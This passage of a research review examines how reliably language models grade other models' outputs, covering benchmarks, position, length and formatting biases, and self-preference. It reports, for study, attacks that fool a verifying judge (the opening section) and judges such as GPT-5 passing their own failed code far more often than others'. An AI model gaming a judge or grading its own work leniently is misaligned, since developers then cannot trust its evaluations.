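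These rewrites cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Allowing agreement to fall further, to 0.488, lowered the fool rate to 29.9%. Neither version predicted human preferences better than the original, so a developer who needs both a lower fool rate and better prediction of human preferences has to test for both.

The fool rates depend on the models involved. A majority of three human annotators agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits that the verifying model flagged, so some flagged responses were legitimate. A stronger attacker might find loopholes that this one missed. More than a third of the attacks still succeeded after the more cautious repair, even though the rewriting model had seen examples of earlier attacks.

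## How often judges are right when the answer is known

To test a judge, researchers choose a set of outputs, get a trusted verdict on each, and count how often the judge agrees with it. The trusted verdicts can come from an answer key, a program, or people with enough time and expertise to check the outputs.

In a small test in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two of the researchers graded GPT-4o's answers against the official answers and agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.88). A model judge then graded the same answers.

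| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge agreed with people on 88.3% of the answers, and nearly all its errors were rejections of correct answers. It accepted 85% of the answers that people called correct and rejected 97% of those they called incorrect, for a balanced accuracy of 91%. Because it rejected too many answers, it gave GPT-4o a score of 62.1%, while people gave it 72.0%. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were consistent with the facts but short on detail.

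### RuVerBench

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of rubric grading. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 checks, each of which pairs an output with one criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The other 843 concern transcripts of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. Judges need the whole transcript because many criteria are about how the agent worked, such as whether it read a file before editing it.

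The researchers tested several annotation teams and hired the most accurate one for each kind of material. The hired annotators and an internal group then labelled every check separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the checks, with a kappa of 0.808. The researchers settled each disagreement by going back to the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours of work.

Eighteen models were tested in spring 2026. The main score was balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports (94.7), and GPT-5.4 scored highest on coding (89.4). The two human groups averaged 94.5 and 90.5 against the final labels.

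The human average for coding combines two very different scores, 94.8 for the hired annotators and 86.2 for the internal group. GPT-5.4 scored between the two. The comparison slightly favours the human groups, because any label they agreed on became the final one. Neither group could lose points on such a label, but a judge that correctly disagreed with it would.

These results support using a strong model to check clear criteria, even in very long documents, but they provide little evidence about unclear ones. Before the test, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective preference, depended on missing information or combined several independent conditions. They would have removed a criterion such as "gives useful advice". Only about 6% of the source criteria were ambiguous or unverifiable, but the sources were benchmarks with carefully written rubrics.

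The table shows balanced accuracy by category for three of the leading models.

| Criteria about | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports: format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Reports: numbers and dates | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| Reports: logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Reports: facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Coding: the requested task | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Coding: planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 |
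| Coding: use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| Coding: system and project rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

Across all 18 models, logic and facts were the hardest categories for reports, and tools and rules were the hardest for coding. The three models in the table don't follow this pattern neatly, and some of the differences between them may be chance. Agents had failed only 145 of the 843 coding criteria, and planning and tools have about 90 criteria each. If the failures are spread evenly, each of these two categories has about 16 failed criteria, so a judge that got one more of them wrong would score about 3 points lower in that category.

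### What the judges got wrong

When Peng and colleagues read the wrong verdicts, they found two main patterns. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of a criterion. For example, Qwen3.5-27B passed a table row that gave a study's market and main conclusion, although the criterion required its title and a particular statistical test. In *requirement expansion*, the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described GitHub's filter for code matching public sources because the report didn't call the filter a necessary precaution.

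Some errors fit neither pattern well. One criterion required a coding agent to address the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, but the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed it on the grounds that the user had written in English. The judge had replaced the criterion with a rule that would usually be more sensible, that the agent should reply in the user's language.

Some models were strict on one kind of task and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated optional conditions as compulsory, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding and strict on research reports, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was lenient on both. A developer who picks a judge for its strictness on one kind of task therefore needs to test it on any other kind.

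The errors of the three leading models overlapped by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors depend more on the model than on how hard the criterion is. But overlap this low can still be far more than chance would produce. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, two judges that each erred independently on 8% of checks would overlap by only about 4%.

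*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench cases that a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge, got wrong. Three language models made the same error in 55.8% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the labels, since HealthBench's physicians often disagree with one another. Still, a second judge will probably catch fewer errors than its own accuracy suggests.

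### Prompts, batches and votes

Peng and colleagues tested three common ways of improving a judge or making it cheaper, using six models and a fifth of the checks.

The researchers first varied the judge's prompt. A strict version required the output to meet a criterion explicitly and completely, and a flexible version allowed equivalent wording. On coding, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. The researchers conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt's wording. However, Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, lost 9.2 points with the strict prompt, so strong models can be sensitive too. The sample contained only about 170 coding checks, so all of these figures are rough.

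Putting several criteria into one call saves money because the judge reads the output only once. Checking ten criteria separately against an average coding transcript uses almost half a million tokens. On research reports, batching changed scores by −6.5 to +2.3 points. On coding, every model did worse with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points with five, which took it from about 80 to the level of guessing. Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two criteria per call.

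Majority voting helped a little. The same judge graded each check several times, with some randomness in its output, and the most common verdict won. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. Five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points on coding, but at most 1.1 points on reports for any model. If a judge has a probability *p* of being right on a given criterion, the chance that a majority of *k* votes is right (for odd *k*) is

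P(*k*) = Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *j*), summed over *j* from (*k* + 1)/2 to *k*

Taking the majority of five independent votes makes a judge more likely to give the verdict it already favors. If a single vote has an 80% chance of being correct, voting raises that chance to 94%, but if a single vote has only a 30% chance, voting lowers it to 16%.

Majority voting helped GPT-OSS-120B on the coding criteria it usually judged correctly and hurt it on the rest. The model was right in most of nine runs on 80.2% of the criteria, and voting made it almost perfect on these. On the other 19.8%, it was wrong in most runs, and a single vote was right only 10.5% of the time. The majority of nine votes was never right on this group because the researchers had sorted the criteria by whether most runs were right. Overall, the model scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

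### Is judging easier than doing?

A common justification for model judges is that it is easier to recognise a good answer than to produce one. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 350 pairs of responses to difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o wrote all the responses, and the questions were ones it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response, according to an answer key or tests. Because the same model wrote both, a judge can't rely on differences in style.

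The judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.6%. A judge that guessed once per pair and stuck to its guess would score 50%, while one that guessed separately for each order would score 25%. Tan and colleagues then asked four models to answer the same questions themselves, and the table gives the percentage each got right.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
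|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3 | 47.1 | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems. All four were better at judging in mathematics and worse in coding, perhaps because a faulty step in a calculation is easier to spot than a bug. There were only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, but the differences were large and consistent.

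Models have particular trouble judging their own mistakes. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, that model's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Other models' accuracy fell too, though GPT-4o's fell much less, from 56.6% to 53.9%.

Judges improved quickly once models learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75.4% on the original pairs, and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9% overall and 100% on coding. Judges' earlier weakness on code was therefore partly due to the limits of 2024's models.

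*JURIST* (2026) also found that judges can work well on code. It trained a small model to choose among candidate programs that DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale wrote for LiveCodeBench problems. Choosing at random would have solved 76.0% of the problems, and a perfect judge would have solved 87.0%. The trained judge reached 84.7%, 79% of the way from random to perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better as a judge, at 86.3%, without special training for the task. The trained judge also beat o4-mini solving the problems directly, by 7.6 points, but this comparison is less informative about judging because random choice among DeepSeek's programs would nearly have matched o4-mini.

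A judge that can't solve a problem may still judge well if it has the answer. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. They added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, where they had found that 15 of the 40 reference answers written by GPT-4 were wrong or badly reasoned. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

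The judges did much worse on questions they had failed to answer themselves. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, when it judged with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with a reference written by a person.

| Task | Had GPT-4o answered correctly? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the correct response of two | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
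| Picking the correct response of two | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Marking one response right or wrong | Yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Marking one response right or wrong | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

A human reference restored most of the agreement on the questions that GPT-4o failed, so the drop in kappa can't be explained mainly by the difficulty of those questions. They were presumably harder for the other models too, and kappa can fall just because fewer responses are correct. With a human reference, even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

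A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions GPT-4o could answer, the five judges had an average kappa of 0.69 when given human references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had confirmed. The average fell to 0.21 with subtly wrong references, compared with 0.46 with no reference, so an unchecked reference can be worse than none. Judges also passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, though a human reference reduced this self-preference.

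*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that giving a judge a correct reference answer helps when only one answer is acceptable, but hurts when the reference is one of many good answers. On 500 question-and-answer pairs, a reference raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. On summaries, a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences as errors, although the size of this effect depended on the scoring method. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers with different ones and found that judges often relied on their own prior knowledge rather than the new references.

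These results help explain why judges did so well on RuVerBench. A good criterion works like a small reference answer. To check whether a report gives a treaty's date as 1648, a judge only has to find the date in the report, not know it already, because the rubric's writer has supplied it. If the writer got the date wrong, the judge will probably grade reports against the wrong date.

### Grading specialised science

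*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compared automated graders with doctoral-level biologists on two sets of biology tasks. BioTAQ contains 48 written answers about laboratory techniques, each with its own list of up to 22 criteria. TwistDNA contains 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, graded from 0 to 6. The study also used school essays and chatbots' responses to harmful requests.

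The grader's error is the average distance between its score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. GPT-4.1, with the whole rubric in one prompt, had an error of 12.0% on BioTAQ and 3.8% on TwistDNA, which is less than a quarter of a point on TwistDNA's scale.

Three people with little training in biology also graded BioTAQ and were off by 18.7%. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's advantage shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. On the essays, GPT-4.1 beat three non-experts by a statistically significant margin of about 3 points. Model grading cost less than a thousandth as much as human grading. These results make a good case for replacing non-expert graders, but they don't show that GPT-4.1 grades as well as another biologist would. The models are also old, and the BioTAQ answers came from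 Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes may be easier to catch than a leading model's.

More complicated methods mostly did worse than the plain rubric. These methods had models rewrite the rubric, split it into weighted sub-criteria, or tune the prompt automatically on artificial examples. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the plain rubric, 43.6% with a rewritten one and 46.9% with automatic tuning. The tuned prompts probably fitted the artificial examples too closely.

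On BioTAQ, grading each criterion in a separate call cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. GPT-4.1's error rose from 12.0% to 14.4%, but that difference could be due to chance. The benefit was much clearer on RuVerBench's coding transcripts, probably because a capable model can apply 20 criteria at once to a short answer but not reliably to a transcript as long as a book.

Results from law are less consistent. In *LEXam* (2025), a group of model judges graded 50 exam answers that three legal experts had also graded. On 34 to 37 of the answers, depending on which two experts were averaged, the models' combined score was closer to that average than the third expert's score was. However, the experts agreed only moderately with one another, and combining several judges' scores smooths out extremes, an advantage a single expert doesn't have. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that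 model grades differed substantially from the examining committee's on a Polish qualifying exam for a national appeal body.

### Asking the same judge twice

Developers usually try to make a judge repeatable by fixing the model version and setting its *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges with these settings ten times each on identical inputs, and verdicts still changed. The likely causes are tiny rounding differences that depend on which other requests the servers are processing, but the study did not test this. It also used only one cloud platform.

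Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped 4.9% of the time on Arena-Hard's pairwise comparisons, mostly on close ones. Among comparisons where its verdict ever flipped, the rate was about 40%, which implies that these made up roughly one comparison in eight. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts flipped only 0.13% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's as much as 9.7%.

Flips matter less for a ranking than for a single verdict, because many of them cancel out. Gemini put the same models in its top three, top five and so on in all ten runs. But the two Claude Sonnet judges' top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. RuVerBench's scores were also fairly stable. On coding, repeated runs of the same judge had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.08 points, which is still enough to account for the 0.7-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6.

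*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that when judges score single responses without a reference, their numeric scores also vary between samples. The scores bunch together too, as in the G-Eval experiments, so small changes in score can reorder many responses.

Switching to a different judge usually changes the results more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari compiled 15 expectations about which of two models should win, based on evidence such as the developers' own descriptions. Gemini confirmed 12 of them in every run, but only 8 were confirmed by every judge that tested them. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and the Sonnet judges ranked 18–29% of model pairs in opposite orders, though some of the answers they compared had been cut short. Judges also differ in strictness. On *K-Bench* (2026), which grades AI agents on real scientific requests, 61.1% of the strictest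 judge's scores fell below the acceptable line, compared with 38.8% of the most lenient judge's.

Arena-Hard has no answer key, so Claude Haiku 4.5's low flip rate doesn't show that it is more accurate than Gemini. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small models whose highly repeatable scores correlated only weakly with human raters' scores.

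## Biases of model judges

Averaging over more comparisons doesn't remove a judge's *biases*, its consistent errors in favour of some outputs, and can make them more misleading. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one writes longer answers and the judge picks the longer answer 60% of the time. Over 100 comparisons, the wordier chatbot will probably win 50% to 70%, and a cautious developer might still call it a tie. Over 10,000 comparisons, it will probably win 59% to 61%, and the developer will be wrongly confident that it is better.

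Good evaluation design cancels some biases. A judge's preference for the first answer has little effect on a ranking if every model comes first half the time, although its judgments of single pairs remain unreliable. Shuffling the order doesn't remove biases related to length, formatting or authorship, because these are properties of the outputs.

### Position

The first studies of position bias, including Zheng and colleagues (2023), mostly found that judges preferred the answer shown first, but newer results show that the direction varies. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles. Four judges saw every pair of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge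 and the prompt layout.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which a judge chose the same position both times, whichever summary was in it.

| Judge | Article first: chose 1st summary | Article first: chose 2nd | Article last: chose 1st summary | Article last: chose 2nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
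| gpt-oss-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. In seven of the eight cases, judges favoured the summary next to the article. A developer who moves the article to the other end of the prompt may therefore reverse the bias without noticing.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges choose by position when they can't tell which summary is better. This is plausible, because the summaries were all very similar and about the same length. But the pairs with reversed verdicts were barely more alike than the others, so the experiment doesn't confirm the explanation.

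Some judges favor one position very strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval and found 908 pairs of summaries on which its verdict depended on their order. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first on only one. Ayyagari found that the same model almost never changed its verdict when it graded identical inputs again, so a developer who only checks repeatability would miss this bias.

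Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no position bias in five judges and concluded that the problem is now negligible, but the test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties, so the judges only had to notice that the answers were the same. Judging two different answers of similar quality is harder. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three small models 1,120 pairs of answers, and reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases.

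Order can affect rubric grading even though the judge grades only one answer at a time. The judge picks a score from a list, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges were influenced by where each score appeared in it. The order of the criteria in the prompt also had an effect. The paper's remedy is to grade each text several times, with every score appearing equally often in each position.

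The usual remedy in pairwise comparison, used by Zheng and colleagues, is to count a win only if it holds in both orders. This discards many comparisons, though. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 would have named a consistent winner on only 47% of pairs. The remaining verdicts do seem meaningful. Zarei and colleagues looked at sets of three summaries in which a judge had named a consistent winner for every pair. At most 1.7% were circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), whereas random choices would have made 25% circular.

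Letting the judge answer "equal" on its own made judges less consistent in six of eight settings. Often a judge called a pair equal in one order and picked a winner in the other. When judges compared summaries on one criterion at a time, having them write an analysis of both summaries before choosing a winner or answering "equal" cut inconsistency by 44–65% compared with using neither the analysis nor the "equal" option. But the judges became more consistent largely by declining to choose. They called a pair equal in both orders 51–67% of the time and named a consistent winner only 9–29% of the time.

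Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so Soumik tested whether remedies for bias increased judges' agreement with human votes on 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. Swapping the order of the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement by 4.7 percentage points. Combining swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a rubric raised Gemini's agreement by 7.5 points, to 71.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.5 points.

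### Length

Length bias may come partly from training on human preferences, because human raters tend to score longer summaries higher. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a 2023 study of *reward models*, which developers train to predict human preferences. These models could learn to score longer answers higher even when the extra text added nothing. In 2023, Saito and colleagues also measured this preference in model judges.

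In the Guardian experiment, the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs when the researchers did not control length. Winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. Zarei and colleagues then set each summary a target of 10% of its article's length. A program counted the words, and the model rewrote its summary until it came within a tenth of the target. With this control, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and the average difference between winners and losers fell to about one word.

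Only some judges favor longer answers. Soumik gave judges pairs of answers, one a padded version of the other and nearly three times as long on average. A judge's bias score is the share of pairs on which it chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. Three judges preferred the padded version, with scores of +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12.

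All five judges preferred the longer answer at least 88% of the time when the shorter one had been cut off. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 could therefore tell useful length from padding fairly well. Applying the same length penalty to every judge would make Claude's verdicts worse.

A statistical correction estimates each judge's preference from the data. It fits a formula to the verdicts, such as

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + *c* × (length of A − length of B)

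and then calculates what the win rate would have been at equal length. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's extra length adds 0.6 to the log-odds. A will win about 65% of comparisons, and the corrected win rate is 50%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports that a correction of this kind brought automatic scores closer to the rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

Both remedies can remove real differences in quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan et al., 2026), models ranked eight answers to each of several hundred medical questions. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of that may be bias, but a doctor might also rank a longer answer higher because it lists warning signs that a shorter one leaves out. Fixing the length in advance is reasonable for an abstract or a news summary, which has a natural length. For medical advice, it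 seems better to publish the win rate with and without the length correction.

### Formatting

Wu and Aji were among the first to report that judges also reward style. Soumik tested this with pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the same kind of scale as before, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at +0.10.

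Formatting can make a text easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small and the judges are more than a year old, but the gap is large.

The likely cause is a halo effect, in which a tidy appearance also raises an answer's scores for accuracy or completeness. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports that Google therefore advises developers to use a separate evaluator for each criterion. Developers can also strip the formatting from every answer before grading. In Soumik's experiment, this would leave almost no difference between the answers. But if a nurse needs a table of drug doses, removing the table makes the answer worse.

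People can also deliberately get model judges to give credit to worthless text.

### Self-preference

A judge's preference for its own outputs is harder to remove, because the developer can't simply reformat the text. Some early studies of self-preference counted how often judges chose their own answers, which doesn't separate bias from quality. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, look only at failures. Their main measure is

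ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with its own outputs and those of other models, and a ratio above 1 means it is more lenient with its own. The denominator excludes other models from the judge's family, since the judge may favour them too.

The calculation requires knowing which outputs failed without relying on another judge. IFEval and LiveCodeBench make this possible because programs check whether an answer follows the instructions or passes the tests. Pombal and colleagues turned each instruction and each hidden test into a yes-or-no criterion. Twelve models then answered the tasks and judged one another's answers by reading them. The table shows the results for five of the judges on LiveCodeBench.

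| Judge | Accuracy | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the twelve judges and also had by far the highest ratio. Both are possible because GPT-5's own code failed only 337 of 5,685 tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of these failures, which lowered its accuracy across about 68,000 verdicts by only 0.2 percentage points.

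By marking 128 of its own failed tests as passed, GPT-5 raises its pass rate by 2.3 points, while similar errors raise an unrelated model's by about 0.4 points on average. A two-point advantage won't put a weak model ahead of a strong one, but it could decide first place. It would also be a serious problem for a developer using GPT-5 to find bugs in code that GPT-5 wrote, because it would miss more than a third of the failures.

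A judge can have a high ratio without being bad overall. Llama 4 Maverick passed 78% of its own failures, twice GPT-5's share, but its ratio was only 1.34 because it was also very lenient with other models. The two failure rates are therefore more informative than the ratio alone.

On IFEval the ratios were much closer to 1, from 0.98 to 1.47, and most could be due to chance. GPT-5's ratio was the highest, but it had only 32 failures of its own and wrongly judged seven of them as passes. Zarei and colleagues also found no overall self-preference in gpt-oss-120b when it compared summaries, so the size of the bias depends on the task as well as the judge.

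HealthBench has no program to check its criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models from different families as a reference. They measured how far each judge's scores differed from the panel's, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and underrated GPT-5 by 12.5. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points. The true bias may be larger, because every judge's own family had a vote on the panel. Without the OpenAI model on the panel, GPT-5's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The two Llama judges were harsher on themselves than on others, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80.

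Self-preference also depends on the grading format. On IFEval, it was clearly worse when judges chose between two outputs than when they graded one output against a rubric or gave it a single score, and it was about equal in the last two formats. A judge may recognise its own output more easily when it is shown next to another model's output.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing answers in the medical study by Ansari and colleagues. The other judges usually ranked Opus first too, so this preference may reflect better answers as well as bias. The studies try in different ways to account for cases where a judge prefers its own output because it is better.

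Pombal and colleagues counted only outputs that failed a criterion, so better work can't explain why a judge passes its own outputs more often. However, a strong model may make subtler mistakes than a weak one, and any judge could miss those. The researchers therefore grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in each of the two hardest groups and 7.4 in the next. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with three other strong models, using only tests that both models had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own code as the other model's, so difficulty explains only part of the ratio.

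The rest may not be favouritism in the everyday sense, because a model that misreads a problem when it writes code may misread it in the same way when it grades the code. In support of this, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges graded answers to financial questions much less accurately when they had answered those questions wrongly themselves. Some evidence suggests that familiarity also plays a part. For nine open models on LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 on outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 on those it didn't. The choice of remedy depends on the cause, since a correct reference answer can help a judge that misunderstood the problem but may do little about a preference for a familiar style.

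Ansari and colleagues keep the answer the same and change the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, and each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the measure is

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

The other judges gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answers an average rank of about 4.7, while Sol gave them 1.7. This bias of about 3 places was the largest among the eight judges, all of which favoured their own answers. The average bias was 1.22 places. In simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on the length of the consultation.

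A judge's bias toward its own answers is hard to compare between strong and weak models when it is measured in ranking places, because a strong model's answers have less room to move up. Opus had a bias of 0.97 places, which was close to the maximum because the other judges already ranked its answers about second.

The study's main weakness is that the other judges aren't ground truth. The physicians' review is still incomplete, so Sol could conceivably be right about its answers and the rest of the panel wrong. But at least some of the eight judges must be overrating their own answers, though we don't know which. They gave their own answers an average place of 3.4, while the average place in a list of eight is 4.5.

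Two common precautions, giving judges a rubric and hiding who wrote each answer, made little difference to the bias. When Ansari and colleagues removed the rubric for 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 places, about the same as before. When they named the author of every answer for another sample of 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Hiding the names is weak protection, probably because judges respond to the style or reasoning of an answer even without a name.

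The researchers' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference. Judges gave marks from 0 to 5 on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and usefulness, but could ignore those marks when they ranked the answers. A judge has less freedom when the rubric has specific criteria and a program adds up the judge's verdicts. The results on LiveCodeBench show that even this kind of rubric doesn't eliminate the bias.

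### Panels of judges

If each judge favours its own outputs, a vote among judges from different companies should reduce the bias, because the model that produced an output has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five models from five families. On LiveCodeBench, the panel's ratio on GPT-5's outputs was 4.18, compared with 20.15 when GPT-5 judged alone. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs, it was 1.29, down from 1.78. The changes on IFEval were small enough to be due to chance.

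GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its vote alone can't explain the remaining 4.18. GPT-5's failures are probably harder for any judge to detect. The judges were also often wrong about the same outputs, which a vote can't correct. Even on tests that every model's code had failed, where the only correct verdict was "fail", their verdicts agreed more than chance would predict.

The accuracy of the panel's members mattered more than how many model families they came from. This fits Rao and Callison-Burch's finding that two weak judges can outvote a strong one. A few strong judges are therefore probably better than a large, varied panel. Google's advice to compare at least two models, which Lagonsin reports, is a sensible minimum.

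Developers can also stop judges from grading outputs from their own model family. But then different judges grade different models, and a model might gain a few points only because its judges were lenient. To correct for this, developers would have to measure each judge's strictness on a shared set of outputs.

### A preference for machine-written prose

A panel can't correct a preference for text written by language models if all its members share it. The ratio that Pombal and colleagues use wouldn't detect this preference, because it compares how a judge treats its own outputs with how it treats other models' outputs.

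Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes a test that researchers at Meta reported in September 2026. The researchers removed a section of a published computer-science paper, such as the introduction, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. Model judges then compared the two versions in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges, and the judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the pairing. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

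The researchers found that these rubrics penalised human authors for deliberate omissions and rewarded models for breadth and fluency. An introduction that covers the whole paper meets more criteria than one that prepares the reader for the main idea, but it may be a worse introduction. Training a model against such a judge would probably produce more of this broad, fluent writing.

To correct this, Meta revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the experts' sections score higher. After seven rounds, the experts' sections scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the models' on held-out papers, having previously scored 4.2 points lower. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later presented training with such rubrics as a way to improve AI research agents' writing.

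The human evidence for the remedy consists of only 38 judgements, 18 of which came from the researchers rating sections of their own papers. People preferred the model trained with the new rubrics to the untrained one in 35 of the 38. This shows that the training improved the model's writing, but not that the original sections were better than the AI-written ones, as the method assumes.

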